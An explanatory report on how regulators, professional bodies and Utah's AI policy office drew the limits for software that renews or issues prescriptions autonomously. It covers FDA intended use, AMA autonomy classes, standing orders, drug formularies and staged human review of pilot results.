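# How limits were set when medical decisions were handed to autonomous software

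## When is software deciding rather than advising?

Medical software is autonomous when its output takes effect without a clinician first approving that case. It may renew a prescription, tell a patient that a scan is normal or change the flow of an insulin pump. Most medical software is assistive. For example, it may mark a suspicious patch on an X-ray, which a clinician considers before making a decision. Software acts alone in only a few narrow tasks, and for each one somebody had to decide which patients it could handle, what it could do for them and when it had to pass the case to a person.

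The simplest way to tell assistive software from autonomous software is to ask what happens if no clinician looks at the case. Assistive software may mark an X-ray, but the patient waits until a clinician looks at it, while autonomous software sends the prescription to the pharmacy anyway.

Software can make a medical decision even when a doctor receives the result. The program IDx-DR checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, the eye damage that diabetes can cause. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, a doctor uploads the images and is told either to refer the patient to an eye care professional or to rescreen in 12 months. The software makes this screening decision, since no clinician has to interpret the images and the doctor who uploads them may know little about eyes. A specialist can correct a mistaken positive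 result, but a patient with a negative result isn't due to be screened again for a year.

Approval can also be largely a formality, as when a clinician signs off hundreds of recommendations a day without seeing the reasons behind them. US law deals with part of this problem. In 2016 Congress took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device, a change that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets in its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to the law firm Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the exemption covers software that supports a health professional and lets that person review the basis of each recommendation independently, without relying primarily on it. Software that acts with no professional involved doesn't qualify, but neither does a program that gives a doctor an unexplained recommendation, even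 though that program is still assistive because the doctor decides. The fact that the FDA regulates a product as a device is therefore weak evidence that the product makes decisions.

### The American Medical Association's classes

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, sorts medical software more finely, for the purpose of billing. It maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes with which US clinicians report their services to insurers. When the AMA introduced its classes in 2021, the code set held one AI service. By mid-2026 the panel in charge had accepted 43, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. In May 2026 the panel also redrew the definitions, because applicants and reviewers wanted clearer boundaries. The current version, in the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, comes to this:

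| Class | What the software produces | What is left to the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Relevant data, with no derived score and no conclusion | Interpreting the data and writing the report |
| Augmentative | A new score, index or category, with no independent conclusion | Using the score as one input to a decision |
| Autonomous, Level I | A recommended diagnosis or treatment | Accepting or rejecting it |
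| Autonomous, Level II | A recommendation that takes effect after a chance to cancel | Cancelling it in time, if it looks wrong |
| Autonomous, Level III | An action that starts automatically | Overseeing performance and stepping in when needed |

The AMA's definition of "autonomous" is broader than the one above. A Level I recommendation has no effect until a clinician accepts it, so Level I software is assistive in the ordinary sense of the word, however much of the analysis it does. Levels II and III are autonomous by both definitions.

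Level II is the hardest to apply because the software must leave "a reasonable opportunity" to stop the action, for instance by sending an alert, and what counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances. A two-day window in a staffed clinic gives a doctor time to veto the action, but a two-minute window at night leaves so little chance to intervene that the software is effectively operating at Level III, even if it sends an alert.

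At Level III, the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* (2025) left it to the doctor to contest what the software had started. The 2026 text adds that the doctor should review performance, typically over many interventions, to see whether treatment is meeting its goals. Such a review moves the doctor further from the single case, which suits a device like an insulin pump that adjusts its output too often for anyone to check each dose.

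These classes describe work so that somebody can pay for it. They don't grant permission to do anything. Permission to sell a medical device comes from a regulator.

### How a regulator draws the limit

A scope limit is a rule fixing which patients, conditions, drugs or actions the software may handle. For a medical device, the main scope limit is its intended use, which covers what the device is meant to do, for whom, and who is meant to use it. The company puts this in writing, and the regulator reviews it before the device goes on sale. In *Content of a 510(k)*, the FDA tells manufacturers to state the specific indications, clinical setting, target population and part of the body, and to keep labels, advertising and instructions consistent with that statement. The FDA then publishes the statement with its decision. A company that sells software for adults and wants to sell it for children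 too has to change the statement, even if the code stays the same.

This limit restricts the seller more than the doctor. Under the federal rule in the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), the FDA judges intended use by the "objective intent" of whoever is responsible for the label, and it can infer that intent from advertisements, the design or the way the firm distributes the product. But a device doesn't acquire a new intended use just because the firm knows that clinicians are using it for something else. So a clinician can still use the device outside its written limit. A designer who wants to prevent this has to build the limit into the product as a hard stop, a fixed condition that always blocks the software from acting, whatever its own assessment. IDx-DR has a modest hard stop, which lets it return a result only if the images are good enough.

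Two US routes to market, the 510(k) and De Novo, matter for the cases that follow. A 510(k) is a submission showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called its predicate. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* defines substantial equivalence as being as safe and effective as the predicate. A device with no predicate can go through De Novo, in which the FDA decides whether its general rules, with special controls for that type of device where necessary, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. A device that passes can serve as the predicate for later ones.

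The first company to take a type of device through De Novo sets many of the limits for the companies that follow. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* explains that granting a request creates a new classification, and that for medium-risk devices the FDA publishes the special controls with it. A later device with a new intended use can't rely on that classification. If the FDA declines a request, the device stays in class III, the highest-risk class, and the company generally has to gather more evidence or apply for premarket approval.

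### How often is the software wrong, and in which direction?

A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many errors are missed cases and how many are false alarms. Suppose a hypothetical screening program examines 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the condition.

| | Program flags | Program clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Patients without it | 180 | 720 | 900 |
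| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the program flags (90 of 100, or 90%). Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it clears (720 of 900, or 80%). Negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who don't have the condition (720 of 730, or 98.6%).

Only one flagged patient in three has the condition. The 180 false alarms cost money, take up time and cause worry, but a clinician then sees each of those patients and can correct the mistake. The 10 missed patients are the more serious problem if the program clears patients on its own, because no clinician reads their scans. With an assistive program, a clinician still would.

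Negative predictive value makes such a program look better than it is, even though it seems the natural figure to use. A program that cleared all 1,000 patients without looking at them would score 90%, because 900 of them are healthy. The figure also depends on how common the condition is among the patients. If the same program, with the same sensitivity and specificity, were used in a clinic where 400 patients in 1,000 have the condition, it would miss 40 people among the 520 it cleared, and its negative predictive value would drop to 92.3%. Restricting a program to low-risk patients raises the figure without any change to the code, which is one reason the choice of patients matters as much as the choice of software.

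### Medicine already delegated by rule

Doctors were delegating decisions under written rules before software was involved. A standing order lets a nurse or other staff member start a test or treatment when a patient meets set criteria, without a doctor's order for that patient. UTMB's *Standing Delegation Order Policy Term Definition*, from a Texas university hospital, covers patients no physician has yet examined. The AMA's *Are standing orders for routine care prohibited?* (2026) lists throat swabs, urine tests and heart tracings as everyday examples. Others are more serious, such as stabilizing treatment for a suspected heart attack.

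Federal officials also had to draw the line between advising and deciding for paper forms. *A-0457* (2013), guidance for hospital inspectors from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), distinguishes a menu of treatments from a standing order. If nothing starts until a doctor picks from the menu, the menu is only a convenience. If a nurse may start treatment first, the hospital must meet the requirements for standing orders, whatever it calls the document. If a menu includes even one item that a nurse may start, such as potassium replacement, that item needs the full standing-order review. Software raises the same question of what happens if no clinician looks.

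Under the federal rule in the eCFR's *Condition of participation* (2021), medical, nursing and pharmacy leaders must approve each standing order and review it regularly, the order must fit national evidence-based guidelines, and a responsible practitioner must promptly sign each use of it. Under CMS's guidance, the practitioner signs after the order has been used, so the signature is a retrospective review, and the practitioner must be free to cancel the order or refuse to sign. Flu and pneumococcal vaccines need no signature. Leaders review each order at least once a year and look for preventable harm and for staff departing from the protocol. The guidance also bars hospitals from using standing orders to restrain or seclude patients.

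Washington State's nursing regulator, the Nursing Care Quality Assurance Commission, recommends in *Standing Orders* (2021) that a standing order specify the patients and the exceptions, the findings to check, the exact doses, who may act, what follow-up the patient needs and when the nurse must contact the medical provider immediately. A nurse who wants to deviate from the order has to consult an authorized practitioner.

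Much of that could pass for a software specification, but the Commission also expects the nurse to use "prudent judgment" and allows for a nurse deciding not to follow the order. The people who write a standing order can leave things out because a trained person will notice that a patient looks grey and is sweating. People writing limits for software can't count on it to notice such signs unless somebody has designed it to do so and tested that it does.

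Pharmacists' emergency refills are a closer match for prescription software. When a prescription has run out and the pharmacist can't reach the prescriber, many states, including Utah, let the pharmacist supply more. In *Pharmacist Allowances for the Dispensing of Emergency or Continuation of Therapy Prescription*, DeRosa, Leung and colleagues (2021) compared the state rules and found little agreement on how much. The most common limit before the Covid-19 pandemic was 72 hours, while New Hampshire allowed 90 days and Alaska 120. Most states excluded controlled drugs, which are under special legal restrictions because people may abuse them, but Minnesota allowed up to 72 hours' worth of those that prevent seizures.

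Some of these limits didn't suit the drugs they covered. Insulin, inhalers and contraceptive pills come in packages that a pharmacist can't split, so a 72-hour limit effectively bans dispensing them unless the state also permits the smallest package, as some do. Strict limits can also harm patients. DeRosa and colleagues mention an Ohio patient who died after failing to get insulin refilled over a New Year holiday. When the pandemic made doctors harder to reach, Ohio raised its limit from 72 hours to 90 days.

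Mississippi's current law, in the Mississippi Board of Pharmacy's *Prescription forms* (2025), is short enough to show the parts of a delegation. The task is to continue a patient's existing prescription. The law covers patients whose prescriber the pharmacist can't reach and who, in the pharmacist's judgment, might suffer harm or discomfort from a gap in treatment. The permitted action is to dispense one supply of up to 72 hours, excluding controlled drugs. Escalation, the passing of a case to a human clinician, comes both before and after the supply, since the pharmacist tries the prescriber first and the patient needs the prescriber again when the supply runs out. For monitoring, the pharmacist must notify the prescriber within seven working days. Withdrawal is automatic, because the law expires on July 1, 2029.

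In each of the following cases, the delegate is a machine, and somebody also had to decide its task, its patients, its permitted actions, and the rules for escalation, monitoring and withdrawal.

| Decision delegated | Year it began | Who set the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to shock the heart (implanted defibrillator) | 1980, first implant in a patient | Manufacturer and FDA; doctors now program the thresholds |
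| How much background insulin to give (automated pump) | 2016, first US approval of this type | FDA, through premarket approval |
| Whether a patient with diabetes needs an eye specialist | 2018 | FDA, through De Novo |
| Whether a chest X-ray is normal | 2022, European certification | Manufacturer, with a European certification body |
| How urgently a patient is seen | Early 2020s, in English general practices | Software company and the practices using it |
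| Whether to renew a prescription | Made public in January 2026 | State of Utah, by agreement with one company |

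## Which prescriptions may software renew in Utah, and why those?

Since early 2026, people in Utah have been able to ask a program built by Doctronic to renew prescriptions for common drugs, including blood pressure tablets, antidepressants and contraceptive pills. State licensing rules would normally prohibit this because software has no license to practice. Utah allowed it through a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract that sets aside a named state rule for one company, one task and a limited time.

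The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can't grant such an agreement alone, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The head of the agency that regulates the field must also sign. For medicine, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. The first term lasts at most 12 months, and the state can end it at any time for any reason. The office describes the agreements mainly as a way to gather evidence on whether a rule needs changing. They affect only state rules, so federal law still applies.

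The parties signed Doctronic's contract in October 2025, and the office published it as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). In it, the Division promises not to act against the company for letting software authorize renewals, as long as the company follows the procedure in its own proposal. The contract also excuses the software from telehealth providers' duty to create medical records and make them available to the patient.

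Doctronic came up with the idea of renewals and approached the state, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The company argued in its proposal that clinicians often renew long-term drugs without speaking to the patient, or after a standard set of questions. All but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. The office liked the task because it is narrow and its safety question is easy to state. A clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug and dose, so the software only has to work out whether anything has changed since then. This is easier than diagnosing the patient, but it requires recent information about the patient, and most of the later argument in Utah was about how much of that information the software has.

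### One request, from login to pharmacy

Suppose a patient who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure has run out of refills. The patient opens a free account. Before the conversation about the prescription continues, the company must disclose that the patient is dealing with AI, how it will use the patient's data, and where to complain. An outside identity service then confirms who the patient is, partly to stop people from opening several accounts to collect several supplies.

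Next the patient photographs the old label or the pill bottle. The software reads the drug, the dose and the name, and checks the name against the verified identity. If they don't match, the patient gets a refusal and an email address for technical support. In the signed workflow, no doctor takes over at that point, but the office's FAQ now lists identity mismatches among the conditions that send a patient to a person.

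The software then queries Surescripts, a network that holds records of prescriptions and what pharmacies have dispensed. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah. This is the most concrete escalation trigger in the contract, and it addresses the risk of renewing a dose the patient's doctor has already changed.

If the records agree, the software conducts a medical assessment in eight parts:

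1. The exact drug, dose, frequency and route
2. The condition the drug is for
3. Whether the drug is working
4. New side effects, or a change in how the patient responds
5. Interactions with other medicines and supplements
6. Recent medical events, changes in long-term conditions, and whether the patient has had the appropriate laboratory tests
7. Allergies
8. Symptoms related to the drug or the condition

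The software can confirm the drug and the dose from the label and Surescripts, but it relies on the patient for most other information. A patient whose blood pressure has dropped too low on lisinopril may feel dizzy and report it, but one whose kidneys are slowly getting worse may have no symptoms to report.

The software compares the answers with clinical guidelines. If it approves, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days directly to the pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system. In the pilot's first phase, a doctor checks each renewal before it is sent. The software escalates cases that fall outside the guidelines, contain conflicting information or suggest a complication from the drug. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist can send any renewal back to a doctor.

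Some of these limits are vague. The contract refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" for clinical complexity but doesn't state them, so readers can't tell from the contract which symptom or reading would send the lisinopril patient to a doctor. It also allows only a "limited number" of renewals before the patient must see a clinician, without giving the number.

Patients have to start the renewal request online and photograph a label, according to *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (Drug Topics, 2026). That may also exclude people who aren't comfortable with the technology, and it does little for someone who discovers at the pharmacy counter that their prescription has lapsed.

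### Does the drug list follow its own rule?

Doctronic's software may renew only drugs on the formulary, the list attached to the contract. It may not start a drug or change a treatment plan. The formulary has 192 entries, ranging from vitamin E and melatonin to drugs that prevent blood clots. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives the same figure. The proposal aimed at the most commonly prescribed medications in Utah, so the company seems to have started with those and then removed the ones that looked dangerous.

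The office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* names only one excluded class, controlled substances, and says that hard stops prevent the software from dispensing them without authorization. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) describes the formulary more fully, as about 190 maintenance drugs, with no controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics or drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

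The list contains no antibiotics. Whether it excludes injectables is harder to check, because it gives generic names without saying whether the drug is a tablet or an injection. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company removed all injectables for safety, and insulin is missing. But the list includes medroxyprogesterone for contraception, a use for which it is normally injected. A pharmacist would probably resolve the ambiguity, but a list meant to limit what software can do should specify the form.

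On a simple reading, the list does not follow the laboratory rule. It includes levothyroxine, which replaces thyroid hormone and whose dose doctors set by a blood test, repeated periodically for as long as the patient takes the drug. It also includes furosemide, a diuretic that can upset the body's salts and strain the kidneys, so doctors order blood tests for patients who take it. Hydroxychloroquine, a treatment for lupus and rheumatoid arthritis, is on the list too, and can damage the retina over years of use. It fits the wording of the rule better than the other two because the main check for that damage is an eye examination, but a chat program is no more able to do an eye examination than a blood test.

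The office's own memorandum suggests that some drugs on the formulary need laboratory tests. It lists kidney tests for patients on metformin, liver tests for patients on statins, and thyroid tests among the advantages of a full medical record. The formulary includes metformin and five statins. Part six of the software's assessment also asks whether the patient has had the appropriate laboratory tests, which would have little purpose if no drug on the formulary needed them.

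Read more charitably, the list fits a rule against drugs that need frequent or especially important tests. It leaves out warfarin, lithium, digoxin and methotrexate, which can do serious harm if nobody checks the patient's blood. It includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent clots without warfarin's regular blood tests. Such a rule would be sensible, but it's weaker than the one the office gave and went on to rely on.

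### Drugs the state took off, and drugs it hedged with conditions

Before launch, several Utah doctors and pharmacists reviewed the formulary for the state, and the office says it removed further drugs on their recommendation. Flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, stayed on the list even though it can also cause dangerous ones, particularly in people with damaged hearts. Members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards publicly objected to its inclusion. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) also complained in an April letter that it had learned of the agreement too late. In May the office proposed removing flecainide and other drugs in its class.

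According to the FAQ, the list no longer includes flecainide or butalbital, a barbiturate that had been listed as part of a headache remedy. The office gives no reason for dropping butalbital, but some products that contain it are controlled substances, the only category the contract excluded.

For other drugs that had worried board members, the office proposed conditions on each renewal:

| Drugs | Condition for renewal by software | Required contact with a doctor |
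|---|---|---|
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Current laboratory results on file, and "no" to every question about bleeding, signs of bleeding in the brain, new use of aspirin or similar painkillers, and recent or planned procedures | Visit at about day 90, then a review twice a year |
| Steroids such as prednisone and methylprednisolone | No renewal of short courses in which the dose tapers off | For long-term prednisone, a visit at day 60 and then every quarter |
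| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Blood test of salts and kidney function on file within 30 days of the first refill | Visit at day 90 |

The rule for clot-preventing drugs is the clearest. A single "yes" answer sends the patient to a doctor, regardless of how the software assesses the other answers, which is much stricter than the contract's general reference to clinical complexity. The first supply would also be limited to 30 days.

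The proposals are inconsistent, though. Ticagrelor carries a bleeding risk much like clopidogrel's and is on the formulary, but the memorandum doesn't mention it. The proposals include a blood test for chlorthalidone but not for furosemide, torsemide or hydrochlorothiazide, which are also diuretics. The office seems to have addressed the drugs critics named without reviewing the list class by class. It asked Doctronic to document that the safeguards were in place. The FAQ's short summary of contract changes includes the two removals and a change to the review stages, but none of these safeguards.

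### Should the software have to see the full medical record?

Critics of the pilot wanted the software to have each patient's electronic health record, and the May memorandum is mostly about whether to require this. The office first concedes that Surescripts leaves out a lot. Its dispensing records show that a pharmacy supplied an antidepressant, but not that a doctor has since diagnosed bipolar disorder, which can make some antidepressants risky. A full record might include that diagnosis, as well as a pregnancy, failing kidneys or a hospital's decision to stop a drug whose prescription still looks active.

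The office counters that human prescribers often don't have the record either. Emergency doctors may rely on Surescripts or the patient's memory. In ordinary practices, a covering clinician may work through a queue of refill requests with little review of each patient's recent tests. Telehealth companies renew long-term drugs for patients their clinicians have never met, usually without records from earlier providers.

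The office's closest comparison is to pharmacists. Utah lets a pharmacist make an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorization if the drug isn't controlled, the patient is currently using it and the pharmacy has it on file. The pharmacist may supply 30 days' worth or the quantity last dispensed, far more than the 72 hours' worth once common in other states. So Utah already accepted renewals based on a dispensing record alone. But an emergency refill is meant to last only until the prescriber is available, whereas Doctronic's software renews the prescription in the prescriber's place, for up to 90 days at a time.

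The office acknowledged a weakness in its comparisons with emergency doctors and local pharmacists. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and may remember them, but software that exchanges text with the patient can do neither. The office also accepted that missing records do the most harm in long-term illness, because the right dose depends on how the kidneys, blood pressure or mood have changed over months. Since the pilot is for long-term illness, the comparison with emergency care isn't very persuasive.

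The memorandum sets out three choices:

| Choice | What Doctronic would have to do |
|---|---|
| Hard requirement | Renew only if it can retrieve the record, or if the patient agrees by the second visit to a free telehealth appointment, after which Doctronic keeps a record of its own |
| Soft requirement | Recommend record retrieval or the free appointment by the second visit, and note the reason if the patient declines |
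| No change | Continue with Surescripts and the patient's answers |

The office recommended the soft requirement because it feared that a hard one would shut out people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate, who may be the people the service helps most. That worry is overstated, because under the hard requirement they could take the free appointment and still get the renewal. It would exclude only people who have no retrievable record and also refuse the appointment. But the appointments would use up doctors' time, which the pilot is supposed to save.

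On safety, the office reasoned that the formulary already excludes the drugs for which a full record matters most, and that a doctor still reviews every renewal in the first phase. But the formulary includes levothyroxine and furosemide, which undercuts the first claim. The missing record also matters more in the second phase, when the software becomes autonomous and a doctor no longer checks each renewal before the drug goes out.

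The office's case is stronger for patients who get no renewal at all. The office cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Renewal software could prevent only some of these, since people also stop taking drugs because of side effects, forgetfulness or cost. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, and he includes being unable to afford the drug in that figure. Even so, a rule against renewing on incomplete information may leave a patient without blood pressure tablets, like the Ohio patient who couldn't get insulin.

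The office also wanted data on what keeps records from reaching the software. Patients who decline to share them might cite privacy worries, technical trouble or the lack of a previous doctor. These reasons are useful to know, but the state would learn them partly by letting renewals go ahead without the records.

For some drugs, the soft requirement would become a hard one. The proposed conditions for apixaban and chlorthalidone require laboratory results on file, so a patient who refuses to share records would have to supply the results another way or see a doctor. Setting the information requirement separately for each drug seems better than any of the three choices, because renewing an allergy spray doesn't require a kidney test.

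### Fewer drugs, or a harder task

Utah's second renewal agreement, with the company Legion Health, covers only psychiatric drugs. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) lists 13, mostly antidepressants such as sertraline and fluoxetine. The agreement excludes benzodiazepines, sleeping drugs, antipsychotics, lithium, valproate and any drug that needs new laboratory work or an electrocardiogram to be renewed safely. That last exclusion is easier to apply than Doctronic's because it depends on whether this renewal needs a test, so nobody has to decide what counts as routine monitoring.

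Legion also limits eligibility to patients who are stable, have a treatment plan with a licensed psychiatrist and have not been in a psychiatric hospital in the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's summary of the agreement, patients are sent to a clinician at once if they show signs of suicidal thinking, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if they ask for a person.

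Eleven of the 13 drugs are also on Doctronic's list, so the same patient could ask either company to renew sertraline and face different limits. The state's agreement with Legion requires the company's software to stop at a sign of mania or a recent hospital stay. Doctronic's agreement mentions neither and leaves them to its general triggers for clinical complexity and complications, though its software may well escalate such a patient in practice.

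TechRepublic reports that Legion is supposed to escalate urgent reviews to a clinician's queue within "24 business hours". Read literally, with eight-hour working days, that means three working days, which is far too long for someone who has just told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts.

A third company, August AI, may do only renewals, and only maintenance refills of stable prescriptions that a clinician has already written, according to the office's FAQ. A licensed physician must write any new prescription and make any change in dose or frequency.

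In October 2026 Utah let Nolla Health's software diagnose mild to moderate acne and prescribe for it without an earlier prescription, which is harder than renewing one. According to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026), the patient scans their face with an app and fills in a medical history, and the software then scores the acne's severity and recommends one or more of eight approved treatments. Nolla's contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars the company from using its permission for anything outside the attached proposal.

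All eight treatments go on the skin. They include tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, and Nolla's chief executive says their side effects are limited to local irritation or dryness. The software may not order any oral drug, and the FAQ rules out isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug, by name. The software must block or escalate cases in which the patient is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, has organ impairment or another known reason to avoid the drug, or has acne that scores above 3.5 on a standard severity scale.

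These hard stops are much more exact than anything in Doctronic's contract, but some depend on information that could be wrong. The software itself assigns the severity score, so if it scores a severe case too low, the stop at 3.5 won't trigger. The pregnancy stop works only if the patient knows she is pregnant and reports it. Such mistakes are usually less serious with a skin cream than with a pill, which is a good reason to restrict the drugs as well as the patients.

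The office says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would cause greater or less reversible harm. Nolla's agreement follows that principle closely, since its software makes a harder decision than Doctronic's but about mild drugs. Doctronic's agreement includes some drugs that can cause a fatal bleed, so it follows the principle only if the software reliably detects that something has changed.

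In the TACTiC trial, a web program decided whether people could take rosuvastatin, a statin that lowers cholesterol, without a prescription. The program had to judge whether the drug suited each person in the first place. Rosuvastatin is also on Doctronic's formulary, but Doctronic's software can only renew it for patients whose clinician has already prescribed it.

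## When was the Utah software allowed to act without a doctor's approval?

All of Utah's prescribing agreements release the software in stages. At first, a doctor must approve every prescription before it takes effect (prospective review). Later, the software can act alone, with clinicians reviewing its decisions afterward (retrospective review) and eventually checking only a sample. Public documents from as late as October 2026 don't report any company moving past the first stage. The software was therefore apparently still only assisting doctors, although TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* described it as renewing prescriptions autonomously.

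The agreements differ mostly in what a company has to show before it can move on. The main measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which a reviewing clinician reaches the same decision as the software.

| Company | Doctor checks every case before | Doctor checks every case after | Doctor checks a sample | Required performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions in each drug group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Benchmarks without figures |
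| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month | Agreement above 98% in the first stage and above 99% in the second |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 500 patients | Regular sample | Agreement of at least 95% and no missed hard stop |

The figures of 250 and 1,000 come from Doctronic's own proposal, which is part of the contract and gives no reason for choosing them. In the first two stages, the reviewing doctors assess whether each decision was appropriate, whether the software took an accurate medication history, and how well it screened for drug interactions and assessed symptoms. The benchmarks for leaving the first stage are the share of requests the software approves, how often it agrees with doctors, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy's system.

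None of these benchmarks includes a number. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that a tool ordinarily has to meet a numeric agreement rate before it gets lighter monitoring, and that missing a benchmark stops it from advancing. Doctronic's contract doesn't make clear what would count as missing one. In its April letter to the medical board, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce promised only that the company would have to demonstrate "consistent safety" first. The department also refused the board members' request to suspend the pilot because a doctor was reviewing every renewal. That reason was reasonable at the time, but it no longer applies once the second stage begins.

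According to the office's summary, Legion's agreement uses the same two counts and adds a percentage threshold to each. The threshold of above 98% for 250 requests allows at most four disagreements, and the threshold of above 99% for 1,000 allows at most nine. TechRepublic reports that the last stage also includes audits prompted by incidents.

The published accounts conflict on how doctors were to review Nolla's prescriptions. According to the office's FAQ, two independent doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage. The company can then apply to move to weekly retrospective reviews, and later to monthly samples of at least 10%. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one doctor per case in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third. Under the FAQ, the 95% agreement must also hold "across hundreds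 of cases", and it is hard to get that many from 100 patients unless many of them receive several prescriptions.

The sources also conflict on Doctronic's second stage. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10% of cases, whereas the contract requires a doctor to check all of them.

### From 250 prescriptions to 250 in each drug group

Under the original contract, the software needed only 250 patients to finish the first stage for the whole formulary. The formulary had 192 entries, so that averaged about 1.3 patients per entry, and most patients would probably ask for common drugs such as statins and antidepressants. The software could therefore have started renewing a clot-preventing drug on its own before a doctor had reviewed any of its renewals for that drug.

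The office has since changed this rule. According to its FAQ, each medication group now advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group, and each advance still needs the office's approval. The FAQ doesn't define the groups, but the formulary sorts its drugs into at least nine classes. If those are the groups, doctors would have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before every drug on the list could advance.

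This is an improvement, since a good record with antidepressants no longer counts toward apixaban. But the formulary's classes would make poor groups. Apixaban shares a class with aspirin, so easy aspirin renewals could make up much of the count. The class for inflammation and pain includes allergy tablets, inhalers, ibuprofen, prednisone and hydroxychloroquine, and 250 renewals of allergy tablets would show very little about prednisone. Grouping drugs by their risks, such as bleeding or kidney damage, would be better.

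The unit also seems to have changed, from patients in the contract to prescriptions in the FAQ. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If 250 prescriptions came from 120 patients, they would provide less evidence than 250 prescriptions for different patients, because a gap in one patient's history could affect all of that patient's renewals.

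### The first five months of Doctronic

The program went live in December 2025, according to Deseret News (2026), and the state published results from its first five months in May 2026. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases. Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget reports the number, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The pilot was still in a first stage originally meant for 250 patients, which suggests a few hundred cases at most.

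The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. Either the first or the second doctor found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended cases. The software escalated the remaining 28% of all cases, for reasons such as complications or the need for new laboratory work. Reviewers considered 31% of these escalations overly cautious.

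Applied to 100 requests, with rounding, those percentages give:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 66 |
| Software recommended renewal, the first doctor wanted more information, and the second was satisfied | 4 |
| Software recommended renewal and neither doctor was satisfied | 2 |
| Software escalated and the doctor agreed | 19 |
| Software escalated and the doctor thought it overly cautious | 9 |

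In the first stage, doctors could ask for the missing information in those six cases before the drug went out. If the software had been autonomous, all six patients would have received their renewals without anyone asking for that information.

The review method behind the 97% figure favored the software. A second doctor looked at a case only when the first had doubts, so the software's decision could still be approved after a disagreement. No second doctor checked the 66 cases the first had approved, though some of those might have prompted questions too. Nolla's first stage, as the FAQ describes it, is stricter because both doctors have to approve.

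Doctronic had reported a much higher figure before launch. Its proposal to the state cites a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, co-written by Pavelle and his co-founder Adam Oskowitz, in which the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. The study covered a different task and measured agreement differently, so the drop to 91% doesn't mean the software got worse. But it shows why a company's results on one medical task are a poor guide to how often doctors will agree with its software on another.

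### What bar is fair when doctors disagree with each other?

Doctronic's 91% would fall well short of Legion's first bar, and even the generous figure of 97% would fail it. The 91% would still fail after allowing for the small sample. If it came from 100 recommended renewals, the true rate could plausibly be between about 84% and 95%, and if it came from 250, between about 87% and 94%.

However, doctors also disagree with each other. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's software as often as they agreed with one another, but it gives no figures. If two doctors agree on about 91% of these renewals, software that decided as a typical doctor does would also score about 91%. A 98% threshold would require the software to agree with doctors more often than they agree with each other.

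A company could still clear such a bar by accepting only easy cases. Legion's bar may be so high partly because its patients are stable and already have a psychiatrist's treatment plan, which probably leaves doctors less to disagree about. Worse, reviewers might reach 98% agreement by approving whatever the software recommends.

A fairer test would give the same cases to the software and to two doctors who can't see its answer or each other's. The software would pass if it agreed with each doctor at least as often as the doctors agreed with each other. But careless reviewers would make this test easier to pass. The office has conceded that covering clinicians often renew prescriptions with little review of each patient, so ordinary practice may not be a high standard.

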